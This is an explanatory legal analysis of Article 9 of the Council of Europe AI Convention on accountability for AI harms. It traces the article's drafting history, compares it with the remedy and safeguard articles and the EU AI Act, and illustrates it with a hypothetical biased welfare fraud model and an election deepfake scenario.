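# Accountability and Responsibility for AI Harms under Article 9 of the Council of Europe AI Convention

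## The Convention and whom it binds

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (treaty number CETS 225) is an international treaty on the risks that AI poses to people's rights and to democratic institutions. Article 9, a single sentence, requires each Party (a state, or the European Union, that the Convention binds) to have measures that ensure accountability and responsibility for "adverse impacts", the treaty's term for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. How much this demands in practice depends on other provisions, which determine whose use of AI is covered and how freely a government may choose its measures. It also depends on ratification, and the Convention was not in force as of early December 2026.

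### Who made the treaty

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union and larger, with 46 member states according to its *Securing the Digital Future* web page. Its best-known body is the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights.

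Work on an AI treaty began in May 2019, when the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, called for a study of whether a legal framework was feasible. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, uses the published documents to trace what happened next. An Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) delivered the study in December 2020. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, then ran the negotiations in ten plenary sessions and in a drafting group that met in private. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and the Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

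Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the talks: seven from the Americas (Argentina, Canada, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay), along with Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See. The EU also took part. The Explanatory Report, the commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, records that 68 civil society and industry representatives attended as observers, but states made the final decisions.

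### Principles in the treaty, means left to states

CAHAI had considered two kinds of treaty. An ordinary convention would have imposed more concrete obligations and given rights to individuals or companies. A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves each state considerable discretion over how to implement them. Framework conventions are the exception at the Council of Europe, but CAHAI saw advantages in using one for AI because detailed rules might be premature, rigid ones might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to join a looser treaty. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, which could add more detailed rules later.

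Article 1(2) turns this approach into an obligation. Each Party must "adopt or maintain" appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures to give effect to the treaty, and Article 9 uses the same two verbs. "Maintain" means that a state whose existing law is adequate may keep it. The Explanatory Report states that old and new measures may be equally sufficient, and gives non-discrimination and data protection law as examples of general rules a Party could rely on. Guidance, circulars, internal procedures and court decisions can all count as measures, including some that have no binding force.

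Existing law must still be adequate. The drafters described Article 4, the general duty to protect human rights, as an obligation of result, meaning that states choose the means but the outcome must conform to their human rights obligations. They expected each Party to review its current rules and ensure that these can deal with AI. The same exercise makes sense for Article 9, since a government can hardly know whether its existing law ensures accountability for AI harm until it has tested that law on AI cases. Switzerland, which signed in March 2025, is doing something similar. According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), as of 28 October 2026 the Swiss government was still preparing binding measures, to be supplemented by guidelines and voluntary commitments, and planned an inventory of where public authorities use AI and where the risks lie.

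Article 1(2) also requires Parties to grade their measures by the severity and probability of adverse impacts. A government may therefore demand much fuller accountability for an asylum decision than for a film recommendation. Each Party does the grading, and the drafters left it to balance the competing interests in each sector. By contrast, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets conditions under which a system counts as high-risk. Stoyanova argues that the Convention lacks such categories because it is more abstract, and that their absence need not weaken its obligations. That seems right as a reading of the text, because the duty to act stays the same, but a government that grades its own risks has more room to understate them.

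The drafters intended the treaty to make existing human rights and human rights obligations effective where AI is involved. They did not intend any provision to create new ones. A state that joins cannot opt out of individual articles. Article 34 permits only one reservation, which lets federal states adapt their obligations to the division of powers between central and regional government.

### The standing of the Explanatory Report

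Much of this flexibility is set out in detail only in the Explanatory Report, which opens with a disclaimer that it may help readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

Such reports exist because the Council of Europe keeps the preparatory papers behind its treaties confidential. Stoyanova recounts that the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly asked for these papers to be published in 1965. The Committee of Ministers refused, citing the confidentiality of the experts' working documents, but agreed to publish commentaries that would help people apply the treaties without revealing what each government had argued. The AI negotiators kept to that custom. When Stoyanova asked their secretariat for the preparatory papers, it replied on 1 April 2025 that these, including the positions of states, were not open to the public. Outsiders have the commentary, the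 feasibility study, four published drafts and a compilation, put online by the monitoring group Statewatch, of some states' comments on the first draft.

Stoyanova argues that the Explanatory Report can serve as a supplementary means of interpretation under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how treaties are interpreted. She thinks it may also form part of the context for interpreting the AI Convention's terms. A supplementary means can confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity, but it cannot override clear text. On the choice of measures, the Report is reasonably consistent with the AI Convention's text, since "other measures" in Article 1(2) is broad enough to include a circular or a voluntary code.

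### Public authorities, contractors and everyone else

Article 3 sets the Convention's scope and treats the public and private sectors differently. Each Party must apply the whole Convention to lifecycle activities by public authorities and by private actors acting on their behalf. "Lifecycle activities" means everything anyone does with an AI system from its design to its retirement. The drafters' examples include collecting data, fine-tuning an existing model, testing and day-to-day operation. "Public authority" covers every level from municipal to supranational, as well as private persons who exercise official powers.

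The Convention treats contractors acting for a public authority like the authority itself. If a city hires a company to run a system that allocates welfare benefits, Article 9 applies to the harm as it would if civil servants ran the system. Stoyanova points out that this matches the general law of state responsibility, which determines when a state is responsible for breaching its international obligations. Under articles drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of bodies it empowers to exercise governmental authority, and of those who act on its instructions or under its control. It is less clear exactly which contractors the Convention covers. The treaty text refers to acting on an authority's behalf, while the Explanatory Report refers to "prerogatives of official authority" and the delegation of responsibilities,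 which may not mean the same thing. Countries also differ on which services are public.

For private actors that use AI for their own business, such as a bank scoring borrowers, Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. A Party can do so either by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time.

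Article 9 is in Chapter III, so this choice determines whether the article itself covers the private sector. A Party that applies Chapters II to VI must ensure accountability for harm that companies cause, while one that chooses other measures has only the looser duty to address risks and impacts. The drafters wrote in the Explanatory Report that addressing a risk takes more than acknowledging it, but that additional legislation is not necessarily required and voluntary measures may be enough.

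Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because the drafters' remarks on acceptable measures cover both. She may well be right about much of the treaty, but the difference looks larger for Article 9. A government that chose the looser option could encourage a voluntary testing code, which addresses risk, and still leave nobody accountable when a tested system goes wrong.

A Party may not use either option under Article 3(1)(b) to derogate from its existing international obligations. For Council of Europe members, these include the European Convention on Human Rights, which already requires states to protect people from some harm by private actors. Japan and the United States are not parties to that treaty, so their existing obligations would set a lower minimum.

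### Three declarations

On 23 October 2026, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database showed declarations from only Norway, Ukraine and the EU. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to make their declarations.

Norway's, made on the day the treaty opened for signature, is the plainest. It will apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors, with no qualification. Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures, and named none. (It also excluded its territory under Russian occupation for as long as the occupation lasts.)

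The EU made the same basic choice as Norway when it ratified in May 2026, but it committed to using particular legislation. It will use the AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. Other EU law, according to the declaration, "may also apply". The EU's commitment therefore offers a person harmed by a company's system roughly the protection that the AI Act and related EU laws provide, whereas Norway has not specified which of its rules will apply. The EU's list of activities is also narrower than the treaty's idea of a lifecycle, which begins at design. That may matter little in practice if the AI Act's duties on providers also cover development, but the declaration does not make clear whether they do.

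### The dispute over private actors

The first drafts did not offer this choice. The Zero Draft of June 2022 and its revision, published in February 2023, defined "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject", and applied to AI activities by both public and private actors. Stoyanova describes this as direct regulation of private actors. The drafts also gave AI subjects specific rights, including access to relevant records and review by a human. The Consolidated Working Draft, published in July 2023, dropped the three definitions, the direct coverage of companies and most of the specific rights. It kept the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, but a later draft replaced this with a duty on states to "seek to ensure" notification. Stoyanova concludes that the negotiations lowered the concrete level of protection.

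Civil society organisations complained, in a statement cited by Stoyanova, that the involvement of states such as the US had diluted the safeguards and led to civil society's exclusion from the drafting. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which had commented on the drafts, raised its own concerns once the text was final. The presence of 68 observers does not really answer the complaint about exclusion, because the contentious issues went to informal meetings of the closed drafting group.

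The argument for the softer text, which CAHAI made in 2020, is that a flexible treaty attracts more members. CAHAI wanted states outside Europe to be able to join. The signatures of Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay give this argument some support, but none of these states has ratified the treaty, so it does not yet bind them. Nor can anyone show that they would have stayed away from a stricter treaty, because their negotiating positions remain secret. Stoyanova acknowledges that the influence of individual states is difficult to document.

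The European Convention on Human Rights binds only states and reaches companies through states' duties to regulate them, so indirect regulation is also less of a concession than it may sound. The more serious loss in July 2023 was probably the uniform rule in the early drafts, which would have required every Party to apply the same provisions to companies.

### What falls outside

Article 3 contains three exclusions, which differ in strength. The Convention does not cover national defence at all, and the drafters took the wording of that exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute. The national security exclusion is optional. A Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic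 institutions. The drafters tried to keep this exclusion narrow. The Convention still covers ordinary policing unless national security interests are at stake, and it covers dual-use systems insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security.

The last exclusion covers research and development on systems not yet made available for use. It does not apply if testing is done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, as a trial on real benefit claimants might. The exclusion also ends, in effect, at release, because the Explanatory Report states that a released system should in principle comply with the Convention in its design and development too. So if a harm after release results from a choice engineers made in the laboratory, a Party cannot easily treat that choice as excluded research.

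### Signatures and ratifications

According to the Council of Europe (2026), Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. The Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories in October: 15 Council of Europe member states, five non-member states and the EU. No EU member state has signed individually. As of early December, the only known ratification was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova.

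The Convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states. The Convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. Even if all four had ratified before the end of December 2026, Article 9 could not have bound anyone, including the EU, before 1 April 2027.

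## What accountability and responsibility mean in Article 9

Article 9 obliges each Party to have measures "to ensure accountability and responsibility" for the adverse impacts that activities within the lifecycle of AI systems have on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty defines neither accountability nor responsibility, so readers must infer their meaning from the rest of the article, from five paragraphs of commentary and, more cautiously, from earlier drafts.

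### Who must ensure what

Article 9 places the duty on the Party, so a government breaches it if it has no means of making a software company answer for harm that the article covers, but the company itself cannot breach it. Stoyanova contrasts the Convention on this point with the EU's AI Act, which regulates the providers and deployers of AI systems directly.

The verb "ensure" is stronger than the wording of some neighbouring articles. Article 5 requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, and Article 12 requires only measures to "promote" reliability. But Article 9 requires Parties to ensure accountability for harm, which is easier to guarantee than the absence of harm. Stoyanova objects to the drafters' description of Article 4 as an obligation of result, because harm alone never establishes a breach of human rights law. A breach also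 depends on whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, could have reduced it, and could reasonably have been expected to act. Her objection has less force against Article 9, since a government controls whether a court or regulator has the power to call someone to account. Still, one official escaping blame would not prove a breach, because the duty is to have measures, and even good ones sometimes fail.

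The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says that "adverse impacts" refers principally to each Party's existing human rights obligations and commitments. The term includes violations of human rights, the narrower category that Article 14 uses for remedies. For democracy and the rule of law, the report refers to such things as judicial independence, fair elections and the separation of powers. Article 9 can therefore apply to a wave of fabricated videos before an election, even if no individual voter can show a personal loss. The article joins human rights, democracy and the rule of law with "and", while the Explanatory Report uses "or". "Or" must be the right reading, since otherwise nobody would have to answer for a system that harmed human rights but left democracy intact.

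"Resulting from" requires a causal link but sets no standard for it. Stoyanova shows from the drafts that the negotiators struggled with this. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for example, limited its main rule for public authorities to AI "substantially informing" their decisions. Article 9 has no such threshold, so national law will usually settle whether a programmer's mistake still counts as a cause of harm if an official approved the output. That freedom is limited because Article 9 covers faulty design and testing, and nobody would answer for either if a country's courts held that an official's signature always broke the chain of causation.

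Article 9 covers both because they are activities within the lifecycle of an AI system. The drafters expected individuals, organisations or other entities to answer for such activities, so a Party cannot satisfy the article by holding the software responsible.

### What the drafters expected of states

Paragraph 66 of the Explanatory Report comes closest to a definition. It describes a need for mechanisms that make those responsible for lifecycle activities "answerable" for adverse impacts. These "may include" judicial and administrative measures, civil, criminal and other liability regimes, procedures for contesting public decisions, and specific duties for operators. Whether a Party could do without liability altogether is a separate dispute. The examples differ in their effects. A criminal court can punish someone, while an appeal body can restore a benefit without finding anyone at fault.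 The drafters did not specify to whom people must be answerable, but the word implies that somebody is entitled to an answer, so a complaints form that no one has to act on would probably not qualify.

Paragraph 68 adds "clear lines of responsibility" and the ability to trace actions and decisions back to people or entities, taking account of their different roles. It also calls for a mechanism to identify harmful outcomes, which matters because someone who loses a loan or a benefit may not know that an AI system was involved. Under the commentary, all actors, public or private, "must be subject to" each Party's existing rules. This goes further than the treaty for a Party that has chosen the looser option for private actors, and the commentary cannot override Article 3.

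The Explanatory Report calls this principle "inseparable" from transparency and oversight, the subject of Article 8, because people can assign responsibility more easily when they understand how a system works. Records of training data sources, testing and development decisions all help. But the report also acknowledges that even a system's designers often cannot reconstruct the precise path to an output, and it allows Parties to weigh disclosure against trade secrets, privacy and national security. Either limit could leave a victim unable to tell who was at fault. A Party can avoid part of the problem by assigning responsibility in advance. For example, if the law makes a city responsible for every benefit decision it issues, an appeal body can overturn a wrong one without knowing why a model produced a particular score.

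Paragraph 70 of the Explanatory Report also reads a preventive duty into Article 9. States must have measures aimed at ensuring that those responsible for AI systems consider the risks beforehand and act to prevent or reduce them. This duty is hard to find in the article itself, which concerns impacts that have already occurred. The difference matters little, since Article 16 imposes a similar duty in binding words, requiring measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, including monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. The two articles also support each other in practice, because a court or regulator can use a risk assessment made before a system's release to judge whether the developer foresaw the harm and what it did about it.

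### Accountability, responsibility, liability

Accountability and responsibility overlap in everyday English, and Stoyanova notes in a footnote that it is unclear why the text refers to both. Citing the legal scholar Samantha Besson, she adds that people normally associate accountability with broader and vaguer mechanisms. The drafters did not explain why they used both words. They referred throughout to a single "principle of accountability and responsibility" and did not define either word separately.

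The drafters' commentary can still support a distinction between the two terms. The passage on being answerable fits accountability, which means having to answer to someone who can demand an explanation and impose a consequence. The passage on tracing decisions fits responsibility, which means attributing an act or outcome to a particular person or organisation. Either can exist without the other. An inquiry may establish which engineer introduced an error when nobody has the power to demand anything of the engineer or the employer, and a minister may have to answer in parliament for a failed system before anyone knows whose mistake it was. On this reading, a Party needs both, and each word has a purpose. The reading is reasonable, but the drafters did not follow it consistently, because they also used "responsible" for whoever is in charge of an activity.

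Accountability can include liability, a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, but it can also have other consequences. For example, a regulator that orders a city to withdraw a system holds the city accountable without making it pay anyone. State responsibility is what the state itself owes for breaching international law. A Party that has none of the measures Article 9 requires has breached its obligation to the other Parties, even if no company or official has done anything wrong.

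### How "legal liability" left the article

The drafts suggest that the two nouns are simply what remains of an original three. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) required a "continuous chain of accountability, responsibility and legal liability for any unlawful harm". The Revised Zero Draft, dated 6 January 2023, dropped the words "continuous chain" but kept all three nouns and put legal liability in the article's title. It also narrowed the article's scope by requiring the "unlawful harm or damage" to be to human rights and fundamental freedoms.

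The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, no longer includes "legal liability" or "unlawful harm or damage" in the article. An asterisk marks this version of the article as a proposal that the committee's chair had drafted with the secretariat and that the committee had not yet discussed. So the deletion followed the first reading of the January text, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell which states wanted it, if any did.

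The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains only weak evidence, from one state, of why the chair changed the text ten months later. Japan listed the "continuous chain" paragraph among sixteen provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and hard to implement, but gave no reasons specific to any of them. The Council of Europe's own committee on democracy and governance welcomed the draft's separate article on public-sector accountability and liability, and wanted it to cover design and procurement too.

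The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (18 December 2023) records the outcome of the second reading and puts wording still in dispute in square brackets. "Unlawful harm or damage" reappeared in this draft as an option, but only in the article on remedies.

| Version | What Parties must ensure | For which harm | Resulting from |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023, Article 14 | Accountability, responsibility and legal liability | Unlawful harm or damage to human rights and fundamental freedoms | Application of AI systems |
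| July 2023, Article 8 | Accountability and responsibility | Violations of human rights and fundamental freedoms | Design, development, use and decommissioning |
| December 2023, Article 8 | Accountability and responsibility, or possibly only measures "that seek" to ensure them | Undecided: violations of human rights, or adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Lifecycle activities |
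| Final text, Article 9 | Accountability and responsibility | Adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Lifecycle activities |

After December the negotiators rejected the weaker "that seek" and chose the broader description of harm. Stoyanova's general finding that the negotiations lowered the level of protection is therefore only partly true of Article 9. Compared with the January text, the article lost its only term for a definite legal consequence, but it now also covers democracy, the rule of law and the whole AI lifecycle. It also no longer requires the harm to be unlawful. In theory, people might now have to answer for harm that broke no rule, although the drafters narrowed that possibility by tying adverse impacts principally to existing obligations.

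### A family loses its benefits

An invented case shows what the article requires in practice. A developer trains a fraud-prediction model on records of past investigations and sells it to a supplier. The supplier adapts the model for welfare offices, tests it on old files and runs it for a city under contract. The city tells its staff to review any family that scores above 80 out of 100. A caseworker with ten minutes for each file sees a score of 87 and stops a family's benefits. The family has done nothing wrong, but the model overrated its risk because investigators used to concentrate on its neighbourhood and so recorded more fraud cases there. By the time the city corrects the mistake, the family is three months behind with the rent.

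The Convention applies fully to the city. The state needs a procedure for the family to contest the decision, and a body with the power to question the city about its choice of system and its cut-off of 80. The city cannot defend itself by saying that the software made the decision. Under the general law of state responsibility, a city's conduct counts as the state's own, so if stopping the benefits violated the family's rights, the state is also responsible under international law.

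To hold the caseworker accountable, the state needs records of who stopped the payment, what that person saw and whether they were free to disregard the score. Disciplinary rules could provide the consequences. But the drafters wanted responsibility to be attributed according to people's different roles, and the city set the limit of ten minutes per file. If every inquiry ended with the caseworker, the state would miss most of the responsibility for the harm.

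The supplier runs the tool on the city's behalf, so the Convention treats it like the city. The state could give a regulator power over such suppliers, or require public contracts to include access to test results and penalties for poor testing. A contract that kept the test results from the city and any outside body would make it very hard to hold the supplier to account.

The developer never dealt with the city and is probably a private actor acting on its own behalf. Article 9 then applies to its conduct only if the Party has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Such a Party needs some way to hold the developer accountable, perhaps a court claim or a regulator that can demand the training records. Where a Party has not made that choice, accountability may stop at the supplier, even though the original error was in the developer's data.

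### Is the duty too vague to breach?

Article 9 names no institution, deadline or minimum penalty, so a government could argue that it requires no particular measure. The drafters described the principles in Chapter III as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality", and each Party may scale its measures to the risk. Every state has courts of some kind and could claim that it already maintains accountability. The Convention creates no court to rule on such a claim, but each Party must report on its implementation within two years of joining, and a Conference of the Parties can make recommendations on how to interpret the text.

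Stoyanova's view that abstract obligations need not be weaker is a partial answer. She was writing about the Convention's lack of risk categories, and her evidence is the exceptions that accompany such categories in the AI Act. That Act lists AI for examining asylum claims as a sensitive use, but a listed system can escape the high-risk class if, for instance, it performs only a "narrow procedural task" and does not profile people. What counts as narrow is open to dispute. A general duty like the one in Article 9 has no such exceptions, so a Party cannot dismiss a harm on the ground that the system did only preparatory work. Her argument establishes that a broad duty covers many cases, but it does not help anyone tell when a Party has broken that duty. Stoyanova herself doubts that current human rights law can supply much of the missing detail. When she wrote, the European Court of Human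 Rights had not yet decided a case about harm from AI.

The vagueness matters most for states with partial arrangements. If a country's appeal tribunal takes two years to hear a case, or its ombudsman can only make recommendations, lawyers could argue either way about whether the country complies with Article 9. In a clearer breach, the city and the supplier in the benefits case would each insist that the other made the decision, and neither would have kept records. No court, regulator or other body would have the power to demand an explanation from them or to order any change. The government would know all this from earlier complaints and still leave the law as it is. It could not defend itself by citing its freedom to choose its own measures, because it would not have chosen any.

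## How Article 9 relates to remedies and procedural safeguards

In the benefits case, a regulator could fine the supplier and order the city to change its procedures. That might well satisfy Article 9, but the family that lost its payments could still receive nothing. What the family can obtain depends on Articles 14 and 15 of the Convention, which are more specific than Article 9 but cover less harm and contain more qualifications.

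### Remedies under Article 14

Article 14(1) requires each Party to ensure that "accessible and effective remedies" are available for human rights violations that result from AI lifecycle activities. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, an effective remedy must be capable of directly putting the situation right. An ombudsman who can only express regret about a stopped benefit would therefore not be enough. An accessible remedy, according to the same report, must come with enough procedural safeguards to be meaningful to the person using it.

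Article 14(1) requires remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". It therefore creates no remedy that the state did not already have to provide, but it confirms that the existing duty extends to AI. The drafters had in mind the duties under Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 25 of the American Convention on Human Rights. Each binds only the states that have joined that treaty, so two Parties may have to provide different remedies for the same harm.

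The measures must also be consistent with the Party's "domestic legal system". A government whose law lets nobody challenge the city might rely on this phrase to avoid its obligations. The drafters tried to prevent this by stating that references to domestic law do not exempt a Party from its international obligations. Their commentary on Article 21 goes further and would limit such references to cases where domestic law protects people better than international law does. This limit is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 14, but the government's argument fails even without it.

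Article 14(2) lists measures that support the remedy. A Party must ensure that relevant information is documented about AI systems with the potential to "significantly affect human rights" and about their use, and that bodies authorised to see this information receive it. Affected persons must receive it only "where appropriate and applicable", so a regulator with that authorisation has a firmer claim to the records than an affected person does.

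Article 14(2)(b) requires the information to be sufficient for affected persons to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". Where relevant and appropriate, it must also let them contest the use of the system itself. The drafters worried that people might never learn that AI had affected them, or might know too little to exercise their rights. They wanted information clear enough to use in proceedings, but allowed exceptions for public order, security and other important public interests.

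Finally, the people concerned must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. The drafters added that effective redress may sometimes include complaints by public interest organisations, if domestic law allows them.

### Procedural safeguards under Article 15

When an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights", Article 15(1) requires that the people affected have effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights, in accordance with applicable international and domestic law. Like Article 14(1), it mostly preserves protections people already have. If benefits law entitles a claimant to a hearing before payments stop, a city cannot drop the hearing because a model has scored the file.

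Human review appears only in the Explanatory Report, which gives it as an example of what guarantees should include where a system takes or substantially informs decisions affecting human rights. The review may come before or after the decision, and where appropriate, reviewers should have the competence, training and authority to carry it out. A caseworker with ten minutes per file arguably has none of these in practice. By contrast, the text of Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, includes a related right. As Stoyanova points out, it provides that nobody should be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them without having their views taken into consideration.

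Article 15(2) requires each Party to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people interacting with an AI system are notified that they are not dealing with a human. The drafters thought that a chatbot on a government website would probably require such notice. They did not intend the duty to apply where the use of AI is obvious or where notice would defeat the system's purpose, as in some police work. Stoyanova criticises both the weak verb and the reference to context, because a person who does not know about a system cannot challenge it.

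The family's problem with Article 15(2) is different because the caseworker, not the family, interacted with the system. Even a strong duty to identify chatbots would leave the family unaware of its score, so the family has to be notified under Article 14(2).

### Adverse impacts and violations

Human rights law distinguishes an interference with a right from a violation of it. Police who search a home interfere with the occupants' private life, but they violate the right only if the search lacked a legal basis or was unnecessary or disproportionate. Article 14(1) requires a remedy only for violations, while Article 9 covers "adverse impacts", a term broad enough to include an interference that later turns out to be justified. A government could dispute this reading of Article 9, since the drafters tied adverse impacts principally to existing obligations.

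| | Article 9 | Article 14 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or situation covered | Adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Violations of human rights | Significant impacts on the enjoyment of human rights; interaction with an AI system |
| What the Party must provide for | Someone answers for the harm | The injured person can have it put right | Affected persons have procedural guarantees; users receive notice |
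| Is an injured individual necessary? | No | Yes | Yes for guarantees, no for notice |
| Main limit in the text | None specific to the article | Remedies already required by international obligations | "Significantly impacts"; "seek to ensure" for notice |

A Party can comply with one article and breach another. Suppose the family appeals, and a tribunal restores its payments without examining the model. The family has a remedy, but nobody has been held accountable for the tool, which will go on overrating the family's neighbours. The fine on the supplier holds the supplier accountable but gives the family no remedy.

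### The family's claim

To rely on Article 14, the family needs a human rights claim. A wrongly stopped benefit does not automatically amount to one, because the caseworker may simply have misapplied the benefits rules. If the model's treatment of the neighbourhood disadvantaged an ethnic minority, the family could argue discrimination. They could also argue that the city's use of their data violated their right to private life. The District Court of The Hague accepted a private-life argument in 2020, when it ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. Stoyanova cites the SyRI litigation as an example of national courts making advances in this area.

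Article 9 may still help if the family has no human rights claim, because an ordinary benefits appeal is one way a Party can ensure accountability.

To contest the decision, the family would also need to know that a model had scored them 87 against a cut-off of 80, and that their neighbourhood had affected the score. A letter announcing that payments had stopped "following a review" would give them almost nothing to contest. The Explanatory Report suggests, in its commentary on transparency, that an authority could provide a list of the factors a system takes into account. Such a list would help the family even if nobody could reconstruct exactly how the model reached 87.

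The city would probably reply that its caseworker made the decision. But the caseworker opened the file because of the score and had little time to find anything else, so the score very likely did substantially inform the outcome. The family could then ask the appeal body to restore the payments and the arrears. Asking it to stop the city from using the model is harder, because Article 14(2)(b) supports a challenge to the system itself only where "relevant and appropriate".

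### An election with no identifiable victim

Suppose in the last week of a campaign, thousands of AI-generated clips show invented poll workers describing ballot fraud that never happened. The clips depict no real person, so nobody can complain of impersonation. Turnout falls in several districts, but no voter can prove that a clip stopped them from voting.

Article 14 offers little remedy here. A voter in a Council of Europe state could invoke the right to free elections in Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, but would have to connect the clips to a violation of that right. A campaign group could complain only if domestic law allowed it to. The AI Convention has no article on remedies for damage to democracy itself.

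According to Stoyanova, the 2020 feasibility study identified the wider social impact of AI, including interference with elections, as a gap in existing law. She explains that human rights law focuses on harm to identifiable individuals. Article 5 addresses the gap only with measures that "seek to" protect democratic processes, so once harm has occurred, voters must rely on the firmer duty in Article 9.

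In practice, somebody must have the power to find out who made and spread the clips and to impose a consequence. For example, an election commission could be empowered to demand records from the video tool's provider and from the platforms. Article 9 would cover a ministry that commissioned the clips, but it would cover a private group acting for itself only if the Party had extended Chapters II to VI to private actors. A Party may not respond by punishing every false political claim, because the drafters made clear that Article 5 leaves existing standards on freedom of expression unchanged. Even if every clip were traced, the Convention would not require anyone to rerun the election.

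### Who decides what is significant

The words "significantly" and "substantially" limit most of the detailed duties in Articles 14 and 15. The drafters described them as thresholds for the Parties to apply. Each Party considers its human rights law and the circumstances when examining whether a system significantly affects human rights. It may also define "substantially informed", as long as the definition is consistent with that law. A government would find it difficult to defend defining the phrase as "decided by", which would exclude every case where an official signs off the result, because Article 14(2)(b) mentions decisions a system "made" separately from those it informed.

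Stoyanova objects that these thresholds divide human rights harm into two tiers, normal and significant, a distinction that human rights law generally does not make. Once a measure affects an interest that a right protects, the person is entitled to a remedy with procedural guarantees. Severity can change how strong the guarantees must be, so a complaint of torture requires stronger guarantees than a complaint about a minor intrusion into private life, but both require some.

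Article 14(1) has no significance threshold, so its duty to provide remedies covers minor violations too. Under Article 21, nothing in the Convention limits or otherwise affects human rights guaranteed by a Party's law or its other treaties. The drafters wrote that systems without significant effects fall outside the "specific new obligations", which suggests that such thresholds limit only what the Convention adds. A state could not cite Article 15 to refuse someone a hearing that the European Convention on Human Rights already requires.

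But the reply does not solve the practical problem. The thresholds apply to documentation and information, and people need both to use the remedy in Article 14(1). If a government decides that a system has no significant effect, officials may keep no useful records, and someone with a small but valid claim may never learn that they have one. Article 21 helps only if existing law entitles that person to the information.

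The wording of Article 14(2)(a) reduces the problem somewhat, because it covers systems that could significantly affect human rights and does not require each complainant's own loss to be significant. If the city's model could cut off a family's entire income, the city should document the model, and a family that lost only €15 a month could use the same records. Governments that assess significance one complainant at a time would be adding a limit that is not in the text.

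### Complaints and explanations under the EU AI Act

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act resemble parts of the Convention's Article 14. Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. If a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 86 entitles them to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation using the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure.

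Article 86 is more direct than the Convention because the family could demand an explanation from the city itself, rather than depend on whatever measures its government had adopted. It also has a significance threshold, but this one concerns the effect on the individual. Article 85 does not require the complainant to have been harmed, but it is closer to accountability than to a remedy, because an authority that upholds a complaint may penalise a provider without restoring anyone's benefits.

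Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in the amended timetable that Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, limits their practical effect by postponing the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. The amended text does not settle whether anyone can claim an explanation under Article 86 before then. A city could argue that nobody can, because its model is not yet legally high-risk. The family could answer that Annex III already lists systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits.

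The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a family scored by an unchanged older model might have to wait until then for the Act's protection.

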